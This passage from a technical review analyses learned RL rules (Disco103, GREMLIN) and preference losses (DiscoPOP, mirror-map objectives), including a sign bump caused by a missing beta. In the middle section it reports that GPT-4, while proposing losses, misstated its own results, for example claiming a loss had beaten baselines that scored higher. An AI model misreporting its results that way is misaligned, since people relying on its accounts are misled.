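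### What belongs to the rule and what to its surroundings

Some apparent properties of Disco103 come from the system around it. After the actions in Catch were reversed, Disco103 recovered far better than DQN, a standard method that learns action values from stored experience. DQN's store held 100,000 steps, so DQN kept learning from experience that was no longer valid for a long time after the change. When Luo reduced the store to 28,672 steps, the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103. DQN did much better when Luo emptied the store at the moment of the change. Freezing Disco103's memory before the change made little difference, which also counts against the idea that Disco103 adapts because of its memory.

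A more robust property is Disco103's ability to work without the signal that an episode has ended. When Luo hid this signal in Catch, A2C's score dropped from 0.996 to about 0.001, while Disco103's stayed at 0.997. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77. In another continuing task, in which the agent follows a moving target, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73.

All of this evidence comes from small tasks. Luo also tried full-scale Atari, the kind of task on which the rule was discovered and performs well, but none of 30 runs of Pong improved by even two points. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network did not respond to any of 18 test images. This suggests that the agent's network failed to train, and Luo drew no conclusions about the memory from these runs.

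### Learning alongside a partner

The search that produced Disco103 involved one agent at a time. When an agent's partner is also learning, the agent's environment changes in response to its own updates. Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, in this setting, mostly using 12 matched sets of runs per task.

Their main experiment varied where the partner's experience came from. A "coupled" partner learned from the episodes it shared with the agent. A "decoupled" partner made the same number of updates but learned from a separate copy of the world. In a task where two robots fly in formation and one shields the other from the wind, Disco103's average return during training was 0.31 with a coupled partner and −0.44 with a decoupled one. MAPPO's average returns were about 0.46 with a coupled partner and 0.45 with a decoupled one. So Disco103 depended heavily on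 a partner that adapted to it, and MAPPO did not.

Luo and Li then varied the strength of the wind shielding across 288 runs. The difference between the two methods in their dependence on coupling grew from 0.48 with no shielding to 0.75 at normal strength and 0.84 at one and a half times normal strength. They call this a scaling law of physical coupling. The trend is clear, but nearly two-thirds of the difference at normal strength remained with no shielding, so something other than the physical link must explain most of the dependence.

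Luo and Li propose that the rule does not account for how its updates change the partner, because no partner was adapting during its discovery. That is true of Disco103, but MAPPO's updates don't account for the partner's response either, and MAPPO was insensitive to coupling, so the proposal cannot explain the contrast by itself. The two systems also differ in their value functions and in how they reuse experience, and Luo and Li acknowledge that they compared whole systems, not just update rules.

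In one experiment, the researchers tested a measured property as a predictor of how well agents later cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They nudged the agent's behaviour slightly, let the partner learn from the result, and then let the agent learn again. The effect of the nudge that came back through the partner was smaller with Disco103 than with MAPPO in both tasks tested. If this damping explained later cooperation, measuring it early should improve forecasts of that cooperation, but it did not in 48 new runs of about a million steps each.

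In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their own partners, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, the MAPPO agents scored 3.0 and the Disco103 agents scored 10.0. Luo and Li attribute this reversal to rigid habits in the MAPPO agents, which spent 28% of the time colliding with or blocking unfamiliar partners, compared with 13% for the Disco103 agents.

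But training lowered the score with unfamiliar partners under both rules. The published changes imply that the agents scored about 13 before training. Nearly all of that came from the two of the ten partners that followed a competent script and could deliver soup without help. An agent could therefore score well by staying out of the way. Disco103's advantage may mean that it leaves agents more flexible, or only that its agents had learned less. Their low score with their own partners makes the second explanation more likely.

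In navigation, where two robots must reach separate goals, a team trained with Disco103 improved its return by 1.07. But when Luo and Li ran the same kind of check, pairing the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. Almost all of the improvement had come from the partner or from the way the two had adjusted to each other. With eight times as much training, Disco103 slightly overtook MAPPO in return, but its teams completed the task in 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's.

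The released weights and code also allow researchers to continue the search from Disco103. Luo and Li adapted 24 rules this way, each over one agent lifetime, to test whether a rule adapted with one kind of partner would work best with that kind. They found no clear benefit. They adapted another 48 rules over four lifetimes each and measured how far the rules' parameters had moved. This measurement shows that the rules changed, but not what they now do differently.

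### A smaller rule from random games

Gaspard discovered the GREMLIN rule from scratch with DiscoRL's procedure, using randomly generated games instead of games made by people. In each game, a random neural network determines how the state, a list of 32 numbers, changes after each of four possible actions. At every step, the agent loses half a point if its action differs from the choice of a second random network, and it also receives a third network's score for the resulting state, between −0.5 and 0.5. Gaspard chose 16 games from those in which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple fixed patterns of action.

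The search used 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than for Disco57, and took about 616 GPU-hours. Each agent trained for at most a million steps, compared with up to 200 million in DiscoRL. Gaspard then trained new agents on 26 games: the 16 from the search, four more random games, and six designed by people, including four Atari games in which the agent received the console's memory instead of the screen.

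GREMLIN beat an untrained version of the same meta-network, with its initial random weights, on all 26 games. On the random games, the untrained version was no better than random play, so the architecture by itself does not make agents learn. On the four new random games, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It did much less well on the six games designed by people, scoring below DQN on all of them and below Disco103 on five. Its results on these games also varied widely between seeds. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 34 and 19.

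These tests also show how much Disco103's performance depends on the conditions. With small networks, memory readings as inputs and 4 million steps of training, it beat DQN on only two of the six games, Qbert and Seaquest. On Breakout it scored 1.6, close to the untrained rule's 1.4, while DQN scored 9.2. All the learned rules used the same learning rate, which may not have suited every game.

Gaspard ran a single search and did not analyse what GREMLIN's predictions encode. The rule could still help test the account of DiscoRL's predictions, because its training games lack one of the two named features. Every step gives a reward between −1 and 0.5, so large, rare rewards never occur. If a search produces predictions of such rewards because they help agents learn, GREMLIN's search should not have favoured them, though it might still have favoured predictions of policy entropy. If a decoder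 found both features equally well in agents trained with GREMLIN, Disco103 and the untrained meta-network, the features would more likely come from the agents' own networks than from the searches.

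## DiscoPOP: a preference loss written by a language model

Unlike DiscoRL's rule, DiscoPOP is a few lines of readable Python. GPT-4 wrote it during the 2024 search by Lu and colleagues. Oddly, at the start of training, the loss pushes the model towards the answers that people rejected.

### Preference training as a loss on one number

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. They can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to increase the reward with an algorithm such as PPO, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this training. Offline preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the fixed set of pairs.

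This shortcut relies on a fact about the penalised objective. If the aim is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Taking logarithms gives r(y) as β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The difference in reward between the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l is therefore βρ, where

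ρ = log[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ]

This log-ratio difference, ρ, measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. Before training, the model equals the reference model, so ρ is 0 for every pair.

Predicting which answer people prefer is now binary classification with βρ as the score. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that any standard classification loss f(βρ) gives a training method, and that three existing methods differ only in their choice of f.

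| Method | Loss f(βρ) | Push towards the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | Fades as βρ grows but never stops |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | Constant, then stops at βρ = 1 |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (βρ − 1)² | Fades to zero at βρ = 1, then reverses |

For small ρ, the average loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)·β·(average of ρ) + ½·f″(0)·β²·(average of ρ²)

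Tang and colleagues require f to be convex with f′(0) < 0, so that the second term rewards a move towards the chosen answers. When f″(0) is positive, the third term penalises any move away from the reference model. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures how strongly the loss keeps the model near the reference. It is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so at the same β this restraint is about twice as strong in IPO.

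The shape of the loss seems to matter less than this restraint. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues trained models with six losses and many values of β. All six reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the initial model, but the squared losses did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Comparing losses at a single β can therefore favour whichever loss that β suits best.

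### The search

In the search described earlier, Lu and colleagues compared all their candidates at β = 0.05. They gave GPT-4 this value and four human-designed losses to start from, and asked it to be creative and draw on earlier literature. For each proposal, GPT-4 returned a "thought" explaining the idea, a name and a Python function. The function took four inputs, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the model and under the reference model.

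Each valid loss was used to train a 7-billion-parameter model for two passes over about 7,000 pairs, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers are graded out of ten by GPT-4, the same model that wrote the losses.

Lu and colleagues listed the seven best losses from about 100 proposals. These scored between 7.900 and 7.978, compared with 7.888 for DPO. The loss later named DiscoPOP came sixth, at 7.916, which is fewer than five points more than DPO in total across 160 graded answers.

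### Whether the stated reasons explain the scores

GPT-4 gave a reason with every proposal, whereas a learned network comes with none. Sakana AI, where Chris Lu worked at the time, wrote that this output "clearly indicates an intelligent thought and composition process". Lu and colleagues published the full log of one run, so readers can check the reasons against the results.

The log contains 18 proposals. Four failed the unit test, and only one of the other 14 beat DPO. GPT-4's reasons for its proposals are easy to follow, and it usually responds to the last score. For instance, after trying a margin, it proposed combining the logistic loss with SLiC's hinge loss, then changed the weights of the two parts, then made the weights depend on ρ.

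But GPT-4 based some of its reasons on misread scores. It wrote that its first loss, at 7.709, had outperformed the hinge loss and IPO, although they had scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.840. It later wrote that a loss scoring 7.738 had slightly outperformed DPO. Another reason does not match the code. GPT-4 proposed giving more weight to the model's recent decisions, but a fixed dataset contains no such decisions, and the code weighted pairs by their position in the batch. With two pairs per GPU, the weights were 0.9 and 1, so this loss, which scored 7.872, differed from DPO only in scale.

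A deeper problem is that nearly identical losses can get quite different scores. In its first proposal, GPT-4 subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ before applying DPO's loss, reasoning that a margin makes learning more robust in support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. Multiplied by β, the margin is only 0.005, which changes DPO's gradient by at most half a percent. The loss is practically the same as DPO's, yet it scored 0.18 lower, a gap twice the lead of the best loss in the search.

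Something similar happened with the one success in the log, the performance adaptive decay logistic loss (PADLL). GPT-4 reasoned that pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label might be errors and should count for less. The code halves the weight of any pair with ρ below 0, and the loss scored 7.941. GPT-4's next proposal added a margin of 0.2, which again changes almost nothing once training is under way, and the score fell to 7.613. GPT-4 concluded that the margin had penalized correct predictions near the boundary too heavily, but random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation.

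Four scores come from DPO or something almost identical to it: 7.888, 7.872, 7.810 (a publicly released model trained with DPO) and 7.709. Their standard deviation, about 0.08, is a rough estimate of the noise. If 100 repeats of DPO varied this much around the same average, the best would score about 8.0, higher than any loss the search found. Four runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, but a lead of 0.03 or even 0.09 after 100 attempts is weak evidence that a loss is better, and the lead may not reflect any property of the loss.

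In a smaller test, where GPT-4 wrote losses for an image classifier, the search did worse without scores as feedback and could not refine earlier proposals. Lu and colleagues also ran the search with and without the written thoughts in the prompt for later proposals. This made little difference, so the stated reasons do not appear to drive the search.

### Held-out results

Lu and colleagues also tested the seven losses on other tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of single-turn instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with GPT-4's and with those of the model before preference training. One version of the score adjusts for answer length, since judges tend to favour long answers. The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with human-preferred summaries as the comparison. The ranges are standard errors.

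| Loss | MT-Bench (0–10) | AlpacaEval wins against GPT-4 (%) | Length-adjusted wins against the starting model (%) | Summary wins against human-preferred ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, publicly released model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | not tested |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 54.40 ± 0.38 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 64.14 ± 0.28 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
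| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 64.41 ± 0.34 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 57.48 ± 0.34 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 56.14 ± 0.43 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

The search also produced DBAQL, AQFL, CELL and PFL, which each combine the logistic loss with an exponential or hinge loss. DBAQL had the best score in the search but the worst length-adjusted score here, as one might expect if the search scores were mostly noise.

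DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 was two points higher than DPO's, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. It did slightly worse than DPO on summaries. Its clearest lead is in the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, where it scored 65.18% and DPO scored 63.34%, with standard errors of only about 0.3 points. But those errors reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. The two DPO models in the table differ by 3.5 points on the same measure, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead.

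Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP from the seven partly because it did well on these tasks, so its results on them are somewhat biased in its favor. They acknowledge that the differences among DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL are mostly not significant.

On a third task, GPT-2 continued IMDb film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. For β from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. This comparison is fairer to DPO because it covers several values of β. Lu and colleagues averaged the results over ten rounds of text generation and do not report repeated training runs.

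On held-out preference pairs from the chat data, however, DiscoPOP was the least accurate of four losses at ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one. Its good chat results, if they are real, therefore did not come from learning the preferences more accurately. Theoretical work often defines success by this ranking accuracy. For example, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), which analyses the family of losses that Tang and colleagues described, counts a pair as an error when its reward margin is not positive.

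### The formula and its bump

Lu and colleagues' name for DiscoPOP's loss, the log ratio modulated loss, refers to a mixing weight that depends on ρ:

f = (1 − σ(βρ/τ))·log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ)·exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The first part is DPO's loss and the second is the exponential loss, an older classification loss. This version of the formula matches the code, but two others in the paper contain sign errors.

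During the search β was also 0.05, so the weight was σ(ρ). The values below are this reference's own calculations for that case. Slopes are with respect to ρ, and a negative slope means training pushes the model towards the chosen answer. The last column uses τ = 1 instead.

| ρ | DPO loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DiscoPOP slope with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | −0.031 | 0.974 | −0.031 | −0.043 |
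| −2.37 | 0.754 | −0.026 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.036 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.025 | 0.847 | +0.039 | −0.034 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | −0.024 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 10 | 0.474 | −0.019 | 0.607 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| 20 | 0.313 | −0.013 | 0.368 | −0.018 | −0.017 |

As ρ increases, DiscoPOP's loss falls until −2.37, rises until 1.44 and then falls again. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the loss is rising, so the first step of gradient descent favours the rejected answers. At ρ = 0 every pair has the same ρ, so the batch gradient is DPO's multiplied by about −1.6. The optimiser, AdamW, largely removes differences in scale, so the first update is close to the reverse of DPO's.

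In the approximation of Tang and colleagues, the second and third terms have the wrong sign, so the second rewards a move towards the rejected answers and the third rewards distance from the reference model. The loss can still be useful, because their condition on f′(0) concerns convex losses and DiscoPOP's lowest values still lie at large positive ρ, although it is difficult to get there from ρ = 0.

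With a single training pair and small steps, ρ would settle at −2.37, where the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are about 9% of those in the reference model. With thousands of pairs, the bump is easier to escape because it is narrow. It spans 3.8 units of ρ, and for a 200-token answer, changing each token's probability by about 2% is enough to cross it. As updates spread the pairs out, some land above 1.44 and some below −2.37, and all of these push the model toward the chosen answer. The resulting changes to the shared weights can then move the remaining pairs in the same direction. Tracking ρ for each pair over the first hundred updates would show whether this happens, but Lu and colleagues did not report this.

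*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* describes the loss as surprisingly having "negative gradients at the starting point". Under the usual sign convention, DiscoPOP's slope there is positive and DPO's is negative. The description makes sense only if the plotted slope has its sign reversed, so that it shows the direction in which training moves ρ.

The labels on the two turning points are also misleading. Lu and colleagues place them at βρ = −2.37 and βρ = 1.44, with losses of 0.786 and 0.878. The loss function gives these losses only if −2.37 and 1.44 are values of ρ. As values of βρ, they would give losses of about 2.46 and 0.24.

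### Where the bump comes from

A missing β causes the bump. GPT-4's code multiplies ρ by β inside the two component losses but not inside the mixing weight, so the weight responds to ρ twenty times as fast as the components do. As ρ rises from about −4 to 4, the mix changes from almost pure logistic loss to almost pure exponential loss. Near zero the logistic loss is about 0.69 and the exponential loss about 1, so the change in mix raises the total by about 0.31, while both components fall only slightly over that range.

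Lu and colleagues noticed the omission and found related ones in five of the seven best losses. In PFL, β did not appear at all. To keep the loss's shape from changing with β, they multiplied by β and divided by a constant τ = 0.05 wherever β was missing, which leaves the loss unchanged at β = 0.05. They report both the omission and the bump but do not connect them.

Putting β where DPO has it, with no further constant, means setting τ = 1. With x = βρ, the exponential part simplifies, because σ(x)·exp(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The loss becomes

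(1 − σ(x))·(1 + log(1 + exp(−x)))

and its slope with respect to x is

−(1 − σ(x))·(1 + σ(x)·log(1 + exp(−x)))

Both factors are positive, so the slope is negative everywhere and the bump is gone. The first factor is DPO's slope. The second is between 1 and 1.37, so the repaired loss is DPO with a gradient up to 37% larger. It is still slightly non-convex at x below about −2.25, but its slope never changes sign. The missing β therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between DiscoPOP and DPO.

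Based on the search, Lu and colleagues suggest that a good objective may need to blend logistic and exponential losses and may need to be non-convex. But CELL blends the same two losses in fixed equal parts, and it did worse than DPO on every measure in the earlier table except MT-Bench.

### Whether the bump helps

An accidental feature can still be useful. The most direct test of whether this one is would be to train models with τ = 0.05 and τ = 1 at the same β, using several seeds for each. At half an hour a run, this would take little compute, but Lu and colleagues did not report such a test.

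The fifth proposal in their run log is a partial substitute. It uses the same mixing weight, also without β, but blends DPO's loss with the hinge loss instead of the exponential one. The hinge and exponential losses are almost equal for small ρ, so the value and slope at ρ = 0 are identical to DiscoPOP's and the bump is nearly the same. This loss scored 7.669, well below DPO. The result shows that having the bump was not enough for a high score, but given the noise, one run does not show that the bump does harm.

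At ρ = 0, PADLL's weight doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, which doubles its slope and raises its loss by 0.31, almost exactly the height of DiscoPOP's switch. DiscoPOP's slope approaches twice DPO's just beyond the bump, then returns towards DPO's as βρ grows. Unlike DiscoPOP's rise, PADLL's jump is abrupt, so it adds nothing to the gradient, and PADLL pushes the model towards the chosen answer on both sides of the jump. PADLL matched or slightly beat DiscoPOP on most held-out measures, so the wrong-way slope is unlikely to be the source of the two losses' results.

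Their common feature is that they give pairs the model already ranks correctly more weight, relative to misranked pairs, than DPO does. CELL does the reverse because its exponential loss grows steeply for misranked pairs. PFL also gives extra weight to mistakes, which it defines as pairs where the chosen answer is less probable than the rejected one. Those two losses had among the worst held-out results. One simple explanation is that DiscoPOP works, to the extent that it does, by putting less emphasis on pairs the model gets wrong. But this explanation was fitted to four losses after the fact, and the losses also differ in how tightly they constrain the model at β = 0.05.

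### The noisy-label hypothesis

Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might help by creating a curriculum, in which the model learns some pairs before others, or by adding useful randomness. They tested neither idea. A curriculum would appear in the order in which pairs cross the bump, and one could imitate the randomness by reversing DPO's first few updates.

Lu and colleagues did examine the third guess, that the local minimum catches pairs with noisy or wrong labels. In the IMDb data, a separate sentiment classifier gives every review a positivity score, so the size of the true difference within each pair is known. They grouped the training pairs by position on the loss curve. The 1.35% of pairs between the two turning points had an average score gap of 0.98, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs. They conclude that these pairs are harder to tell apart, which they see as support for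 the guess.

The figures for the two outer groups weaken this argument. As printed, the average gap is 4.09 for the 6.22% of pairs below the minimum and 1.14 for the 92.43% above the maximum. The weighted average would then be about 1.3, but the overall average is 3.86. Swapping the two means gives exactly 3.86, so the pairs below the minimum almost certainly have the small gap of 1.14, close to that of the trapped pairs.

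So small gaps occur wherever the model has failed to rank a pair clearly the right way, whether or not the bump keeps the pair there. Any loss would probably produce this pattern, because nearly equal answers are hard to rank. The obvious control is to sort the pairs by ρ in a model trained with DPO, but Lu and colleagues do not report doing this. If they sorted by βρ, as their labels indicate, the middle group is also twenty times as wide as the bump.

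A small gap in sentiment scores also doesn't mean that the label is wrong. The scores could have shown directly how often the rejected review was the more positive one, but the published analysis uses only the absolute difference. A loss that protects against wrong labels should mainly reduce its gradient on pairs far to the left, where the model firmly disagrees with the label, but DiscoPOP's gradient on those pairs is the same as DPO's.

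Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show what a loss needs for provable protection. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every score z. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + εK

As long as ε is below one half, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so flipped labels do not change which model is best. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), has this property. Like DiscoPOP, it is non-convex, but it never increases as z grows. Its gradient approaches zero as z becomes large in either direction, so a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way has little influence.

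DiscoPOP is not symmetric, because the sum f(ρ) + f(−ρ) is not constant. The sum stays between about 1.58 and 1.69 for ρ up to 20, which is flatter than DPO's. Beyond that it grows as DPO's does, reaching about 5 at ρ = 100. Non-convexity can help with noise, but DiscoPOP's form of non-convexity does not guarantee robustness to it.

Nishimori and colleagues tested their losses by deliberately flipping labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, then had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of the comparisons and DPO won 60.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, they won 60.7% and 55.5%, so the sigmoid loss's lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. On a second dataset, its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. They did not test DiscoPOP. If the noisy-label hypothesis is right, DiscoPOP's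 lead over DPO should also grow when labels are flipped. Running this experiment with DiscoPOP would test the hypothesis far better than sorting pairs after training.

### Failures at extreme values of β

In the IMDb experiments, DiscoPOP failed to train properly when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. Lu and colleagues say this probably happened because the search used only β = 0.05.

At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, the opposite of its task. Lu and colleagues suspect that it had settled in the local minimum, and the formula supports this explanation. In the corrected code, the bump always lies between βρ = −0.12 and βρ = 0.07, so its width in ρ is 0.19/β. To get past it, a pair's ρ has to rise to 1.44 at β = 0.05 but to 7.2 at β = 0.01, against the gradient all the way. This is the best evidence that the bump harms training.

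At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model's outputs became invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a steep gradient on the bump and suggest clipping the gradient. Numerical overflow could also be the cause. The published code computes the exponential loss first and then multiplies it by the mixing weight. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−βρ) overflows to infinity when βρ falls below about −89, where the mixing weight has already rounded to zero, and infinity times zero is an invalid number. This would take a ρ of about −1,770 at β = 0.05 but only −36 at β = 2.5, which a model could reach after one bad update. If the corrected code has the same structure, clipping would not help, but rewriting the product as a single exponential would.

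### Later losses written by language models

DiscoPOP is now a standard option in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the library's documentation page, gives a theoretical reason for most of the other loss types, such as a model of flipped labels. For DiscoPOP it gives only results, stating that the loss outperformed others on all three held-out tasks, although DPO scored slightly higher on three of the four measures for summaries.

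Later searches use the same basic method. Goldie and colleagues built their language-model search on the DiscoPOP code. Alfano and colleagues suggest combining DiscoPOP's loss with the part of the objective that they learn separately.

*AutoPref*, which finds objectives for combinatorial problems, uses a deliberately simple search. Its main change is to check how each objective behaves before any training run. Such a check could have detected DiscoPOP's bump in a fraction of a second by computing the slope at ρ = 0. It is less clear whether the check should have rejected the loss, because a strict rule would also exclude any useful loss that breaks the usual conditions.

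*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, from March 2026, moves from fixed preference pairs to reinforcement learning. Its language-model agents start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt. They evaluated 64 candidate algorithms and found some with substantial gains on mathematics benchmarks. The search also adds a step in which the agents reflect on the accumulated evidence to try to work out when a mechanism helps, as well as whether it does. If near-copies of one loss can differ by 0.18 or more, as in the DiscoPOP log, the agents need repeated runs of the baseline for that evidence to be reliable.

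## Preference objectives learned on simulated robots and moved to language models

Each score in the search for DiscoPOP took a lot of compute and was noisy. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, which first appeared in 2024 and in revised form at NeurIPS 2025, Alfano and colleagues moved the search to a simulated robot. Robot controllers take little enough compute to train tens of thousands of times, and the simulator supplies the true reward, which nobody has for a chatbot's answers. The researchers then used what they had learned to design a loss for language models.

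### Mirror maps

The KL divergence in DPO's starting objective belongs to a large family, and a mirror map picks out one member. A mirror map is a strictly convex function h of the policy, and its Bregman divergence is

D(π, π_old) = h(π) − h(π_old) − ∇h(π_old)·(π − π_old)

This is the gap between h and its tangent at the old policy. Because h is convex, it never falls below its tangent, so the gap is never negative. The gap and its gradient are both zero where the two policies agree. It therefore meets Mirror Learning's conditions for a drift function.

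The familiar mirror map is the negative entropy, the sum of π·log π over the actions, and its Bregman divergence is the KL divergence. Another is half the sum of π², whose Bregman divergence is half the squared distance between the policies. Alfano and colleagues search over such maps by building the mirror map h from one increasing function, φ⁻¹, which gives the slope of h with respect to each action's probability. For the negative entropy, φ⁻¹(x) is log x, up to a constant, and for the squared map it is x.

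In reinforcement learning, the mirror map determines how an agent turns its scores for actions into probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) derives that with the negative entropy, the policy is proportional to exp(ηf), where f is the score and η the step size. In the two-door example, let the scores be the returns, 1.8 for the right door and 1 for the left. With η = 1, the right door gets a probability of 0.69 under the negative entropy and 0.90 under the squared map. With η = 2, it gets 0.83 under the negative entropy, which always gives every action some probability, and 1 under the squared map, which leaves the left door with none.

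The same substitution changes a preference loss. If D replaces the KL divergence in the derivation of DPO, the score βρ becomes

β·[φ⁻¹(π(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_w))] − β·[φ⁻¹(π(y_l)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_l))]

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. With the logarithm this is DPO's score again, and doubling an answer's probability counts the same from 0.001 to 0.002 as from 0.1 to 0.2. With φ⁻¹(x) = x, the second change would count a hundred times as much. The derivation also requires φ⁻¹ to fall to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so that the best policy never rules out an answer. The squared map fails this condition: if the best policy gives two bad answers a probability of zero, their probabilities no longer show which is worse.

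### The earlier search for mirror maps

The idea of learning the map came from work on ordinary reinforcement learning. Alfano, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent*, first searched for a map on grid worlds. They represented φ⁻¹ by a small network with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, so that its output could only rise as its input rose. They added a·x + b·log x to the output so that φ⁻¹ could still take the form of either familiar map. On five held-out grid worlds and on average over 256 random ones, the learned map performed best, followed by the squared map and then the negative entropy.

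Existing theory did not predict this. The standard guarantee limits how far an agent can end up from the best policy, and its error floor depends on the largest error in the agent's estimates of action values. The mirror map hardly appears in it. In grid worlds the team could compute the true values, and they found that the learned map had the best final performance and the largest estimation errors. (Better policies earn more reward, so their values are larger and may simply leave room for larger errors.)

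A second bound, which did somewhat better, limits how much one update can reduce performance to the estimation error times the size of the policy change, divided by 1 − γ. Early in training, the learned map made the smallest changes and had the fewest dips in performance, which Alfano and colleagues take as support for the bound. But the bound depends on the product of the error and the change, and they plotted the two separately. A smaller change doesn't tighten the bound if a larger error offsets it.

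They also learned a separate map for each of five harder tasks (two classic control problems and three MinAtar games). On Space Invaders, the learned map scored 170 and the negative entropy scored 82, although the other settings had been tuned for the negative entropy. All five maps gave the worst actions a probability of exactly zero even when the differences in score were fairly small. The team suggested that this saves samples the agent would otherwise waste on bad actions.

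The transfer results show that cutting off the worst actions does not by itself make a map good. All five learned maps do this, and a map learned on one task beat the negative entropy on another in 16 of 20 pairings. But the map learned on Freeway scored only 3.2 on Asterix, where the negative entropy scored 17.8 and the map learned on Asterix scored 30.2.

### Preferences between robot trajectories

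For preference training, Alfano and colleagues searched over more than the mirror map. In outline, their one-step family maximises

ψ(π(y_w)) + λ·g( φ⁻¹(π(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l)) )

The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, and the second compares that answer with the rejected one. The search could learn ψ and φ⁻¹ with g fixed at DPO's log σ, or learn all three. A two-step family of objectives first trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, then trains it on comparisons only.

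The "answers" here are trajectories of 1,000 steps by Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. An agent that had learned to walk normally had to learn to walk without using one leg. The original agent earned a reward of 1,700 on this task, and a target agent trained on it directly earned 3,900. A simulated judge compared 1,280 pairs of trajectories, usually preferring the one with more reward. In the base data, each pair had one trajectory from each agent. In the noisy data, the team flipped some of the judge's labels. In the mixed-quality data, they drew each trajectory from either agent at random, so about half the pairs compared an agent with itself.

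The search used evolution strategies. In each of 256 generations, 256 agents trained on the preference pairs with perturbed versions of the objective, and each agent's score was its average true reward over 100 new trajectories. Finding one objective therefore took about 65,000 training runs, compared with about 100 in the search for DiscoPOP.

The table gives the average reward of 25 agents for some of the objectives. CPO compares answers without a reference model and adds an imitation term. SimPO has no imitation term and trains the model to prefer the chosen answer by a margin. The linear objective is SLiC's without the cutoff.

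| Objective | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Linear | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
| Learned on mixed quality | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
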